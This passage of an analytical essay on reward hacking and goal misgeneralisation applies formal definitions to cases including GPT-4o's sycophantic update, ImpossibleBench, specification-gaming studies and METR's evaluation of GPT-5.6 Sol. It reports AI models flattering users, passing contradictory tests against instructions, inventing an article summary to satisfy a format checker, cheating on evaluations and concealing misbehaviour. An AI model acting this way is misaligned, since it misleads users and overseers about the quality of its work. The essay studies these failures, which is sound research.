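A model may also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct in every training example. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In one example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where the coin used to be.

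Finally, a well-trained model may receive an incomplete instruction, like the tourist's request for a museum route that left out the river.

Terminology varies, and Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. But these problems have different remedies. Developers can correct the reward if it is wrong, vary the training examples if the model has learned the wrong goal, and have the model ask questions if the instruction is incomplete.

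### A reward that favoured flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

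In Pan and colleagues' terms, this looks like misweighting. Suppose the main reward gives 1 to a frank answer and 0.4 to a flattering one, while the ratings give them 0 and 1 respectively. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward $1-w$, the flattering answer scores higher when $w$ exceeds 0.375.

The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues fits this case well, with the old model as the natural reference policy. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings probably did track quality under the old model. OpenAI then judged the new model worse than the old one. The definition of Skalse and colleagues also applies, but it is less informative because nearly every pair of rewards is hackable. Inverse reward design would treat the ratings as evidence of what users want instead of simply maximising them. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's terms, the model violated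 its developers' expectations, since OpenAI says it did not intend these effects. Whether the reward was misspecified in Mechergui and Sreedharan's strict sense depends on what the developers predicted it would produce.

It is harder to say whose objective the reward should have served. Some users who pressed thumbs-up presumably enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default cannot capture every preference. None of the definitions specifies how to combine these users' expectations into one reward.

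### Rewards made wrong on purpose

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) built pairs of true and misspecified rewards for three tasks, because real cases rarely come with a true reward for comparison.

| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer within a word limit | 1 if the answer is within the limit | 1 if it is over the limit |
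| Divide one point between two answers that people liked equally, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model | Highest for an equal split | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini and 0.1 to Claude |
| Solve a coding problem with ten tests | 1 if the code passes every test | 1 if it passes at least one test and fails at least one |

In the word-limit and coding tasks, an answer counts as reward hacking if it earns the misspecified reward but not the true one. In the judging task, an answer counts as reward hacking if its scores are closer to the biased split than to the equal one. These criteria make the labeling automatic, but the other definitions classify the same rewards differently.

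The two word-limit rewards always add to 1, so their correlation is −1 under any reference policy whose answers vary. No solution to a coding problem can earn both coding rewards, so the correlation between those rewards cannot be positive. Laidlaw and colleagues require a positive correlation for a reward to count as a proxy. Under their definition, neither misspecified reward is a proxy, so pursuing either one is not reward hacking.

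In the judging task, the correlation between the true and misspecified rewards depends on the reference policy. If $p$ is the score given to Gemini, the true reward is $1-|p-0.5|$ and the misspecified reward is $1-|p-0.9|$. Both rise with $p$ up to 0.5, but between 0.5 and 0.9 the true reward falls by as much as the misspecified reward rises. The correlation is 1 if the reference judge always favours Claude by varying amounts, and −1 if it always favours Gemini with scores that vary between 0.5 and 0.9.

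A developer who wants short answers would not expect to get them by rewarding long ones. The word-limit reward is not human-sufficient, so strictly it isn't misspecified under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition. These pairs are useful when an experiment needs labels that are certain, but two of them resemble a sign error more than an honest mistake. In practice, an incomplete set of tests would reward full solutions as well as partial ones.

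### When the right answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately produced goal misgeneralisation. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained ten fairly small language models on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training set the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. In both versions, the reward for choosing the right option was correct for every question.

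On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 percent right after training on varied positions. After training on the other version, it got 26 percent right, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99 percent of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. Some larger Qwen models kept their high accuracy under the same training.

This reward is not misspecified under any of the definitions. It is identical to the true reward, so the pair is unhackable and the correlation is 1. On shuffled questions the only optimal policy is to answer correctly, so the reward isn't misspecified under the expectations account either, although the trained policy is not expectation-aligned. This result is helpful because it can keep a developer from rewriting the reward when the fault is elsewhere.

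The result depends on treating the training questions as separate from the reward. On those questions alone, always choosing A is optimal and meets every expectation about which option the model selects. If the specification includes the questions, it doesn't distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut of always choosing A. Lavaland had the same problem, because the two sensors agreed everywhere on the designer's map. Inverse reward design would treat both goals as possible. The definitions don't settle whether the fault is in the specification or the learning.

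The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from choosing A 27 percent of the time to 77 percent. On one moral question, it picked a harmful option in 84 percent of samples when that option was listed as A and never when it was listed as B. Further training on shuffled questions restored some models, but in two runs Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 percent of the MMLU questions. Fifty questions are too few for precise figures. Each definition applies to behaviour in a given domain, so a model that meets the definition there may still carry a bad habit into another domain.

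### Tests that contradict the instruction

Developers often tell a coding agent both what a program should do and which tests it should pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the two conflict. They took short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and faults in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the description requires 2. In the main experiments, they instructed the agent to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass violated the instructions.

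On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with one altered value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one altered value. Its pass rate on LiveCodeBench's contradictory tests was 92 percent under the loosest instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. On SWE-bench's contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced the rate only from 66 to 54 percent. The rate fell further, to 9 percent, when GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a person, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

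The agents received no training reward during these evaluations, so applying the definitions requires treating passing the tests as the proxy. Code that passes is usually correct on the original tasks, so the proxy is reasonable there, but on the altered tasks passing always involves a violation. If the reference policy is a programmer who stops and reports the conflict, an agent that passes is hacking. Under inverse reward design, we would treat each test as evidence of what the developer wanted, and a test that contradicts a clear description as a probable mistake.

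The expectations account fits especially closely if the developer doesn't know that the tests are wrong. This developer believes in a domain where an agent that passes the tests without tampering with them produces the right program. In the actual domain, no program can satisfy both the tests and the description, so the agent should report the conflict.

It is unclear which error the agents' behaviour reflects. The loosest instructions told them both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so the contradiction may explain part of the 92 percent. It cannot explain the 54 percent, which occurred even though the agents were told to stop. The same behaviour could result from training that rewarded passes nobody wanted, or from training in which all the tests were sound but the model learned to pass tests instead of writing correct programs.

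*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, to look for the influence of training. It counts an action as gaming if the action scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. In one of its eight settings, an agent invents a summary of an article missing from its files, because the scoring program checks only the format.

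Gaming became more frequent after training in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which is consistent with models learning to game from coding tasks. But some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in a task to game it. The researchers also had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they could not tell how much gaming those runs had rewarded. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as evidence that rewards open to gaming can lead to sabotage and deception in other tasks.

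### When the score is in doubt

Evaluators face the same problem as developers, because a benchmark score is a proxy for ability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

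| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The cheating attempts are clear violations under the expectations account. They earn no reward if the true reward is for solving tasks within the rules. A model that cheated on most tasks would be hacking relative to a reference policy that solves some of them honestly. Inverse reward design would interpret the score in light of METR's aim, which was to measure ability.

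But none of this shows how long the horizon is. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if the model could not. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concludes from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model is not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

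The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

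Whether a faulty test makes a reward misspecified depends on the fault and on the definition. Some tests cover too little, so incomplete programs pass. Rewarding a model for passing them would be misspecified on the expectations account, and the model would incur regret if it stopped at an incomplete program. Other tests are too strict and require details the prompt never mentions, such as a particular name. Every program that passes a strict but otherwise sound test may be exactly what the user wanted, so a reward for passing need not be misspecified or lead to regret. But it still forms a hackable pair with the true reward. A model that always writes a correct program with a name the test rejects scores 0, while one that writes an acceptable program half the time and a broken one otherwise scores 0.5, even though the first model is better by the true reward.

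Under inverse reward design, a strict test is evidence of how the original programmers solved the problem, but only weak evidence that the name it requires matters. The audit also found prompts that omit requirements or mislead the model. These faults are in the prompt, and rewriting the tests is only one way to remove the conflict between the two.

According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a test that covers too little, about 23 to 25 percent of the benchmark was unfair to correct programs, so a model that solved everything else would score only about 75 to 77 percent. The best models scored higher, perhaps because they guessed or remembered some unstated requirements, or because some tasks that reviewers called broken are still passable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the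 whole set, raises the possibility of memorisation too. It found 15 to 24 percent of the cases unsolvable, which is close to OpenAI's result without the low-coverage tests.

### Measuring what users expect

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (ICML 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tried to use real conversations to identify what users want, instead of assuming it. They drew on 4.8 million interactions between people and AI systems and treated a user's follow-up message as evidence of what the first answer lacked. The resulting benchmark, ExpectBench, contains 12,000 interactions with 34,876 expectations, about three per interaction.

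GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well new answers from six models met these expectations. Its own answers averaged 2.72, the highest score, and the other five models averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. The researchers also asked models to predict the expectations from the first message alone. Even with ten guesses, the best model predicted only about 40 percent of them.

GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with human annotators' on a sample of 283 expectations, so the scoring is probably sound. The selection of expectations is a bigger limitation. Users seldom follow up on expectations that the first answer satisfied, so the benchmark mostly contains things that an earlier model got wrong, and a low score does not mean that most users are dissatisfied. Some people may also have discovered what they wanted only after reading the answer. Five of the six models are small, and all six are well behind the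 best models of late 2026.

ExpectBench uses "expectation" more narrowly than Mechergui and Sreedharan do. It records what users wanted from an answer, but not what they believed about the model. Someone who asks for working code may think the model has run it, and so never ask for a test. To study that kind of mistake, researchers would have to ask people, before they read the model's answer, what they think it can see and do.

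### Knowing what someone wants and doing it

GPT-5 passed the impossible tests even though it had the developer's intention in writing. The theory-of-mind account traces many failures to what people wrongly believe about an agent, but this result doesn't refute the definitions, because they judge a policy by what it does, whatever the agent knows. It does undermine the proposed remedy's assumption that an agent will try to meet people's expectations once it has them. Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent looks for a policy that satisfies a list of expectations because its designers programmed it to, whereas a language model trained on rewards may have the same information and not act on it.

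The experiment with option A shows a similar gap in a simpler form. In 19 percent of the test questions, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning contained the right number but the model chose a wrong option, usually A. This never happened after training on varied positions. Using a language model as the judge gave a rate of 66 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues also give an example of a model that rejects A in its reasoning and then selects it. These models had worked out the answer, which is not quite the same as knowing what a user wants.

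Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of gaming. If it were, models should game less when they reason more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. Telling models not to use a particular exploit usually reduced gaming but did not end it. METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, which would make little sense unless the model in some way represented that people would disapprove.

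One result from Li and colleagues casts some doubt on their conclusion that models fail mainly because they don't infer what users want. Training two models to predict users' expectations raised one model's average score from 2.17 to 2.21 and left the other's at 2.39. Training them on answers that met those expectations raised the scores to 2.33 and 2.44. The prediction training may have failed to improve the models' predictions, but the result gives little support to the idea that better predictions are enough.

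The strongest evidence on the other side is the fall from 92 to 1 percent when GPT-5 received stricter instructions on short coding problems. Spelling out the expectation was almost enough there, but not on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a model, in a fresh conversation, whether the user would accept its solution. If the model usually answers no about solutions it had submitted, more information about the user is unlikely to help.

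The theory-of-mind account still explains the developer's side of the failure. A developer who writes "follow the description" and assumes the model will do so has a false belief about how the model chooses, like the researchers who expected their boat to finish the race. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's terms, the developer's planning function is wrong. Correcting it would keep the developer from being surprised, but getting the model to follow the description would still require changing the model or its working conditions.
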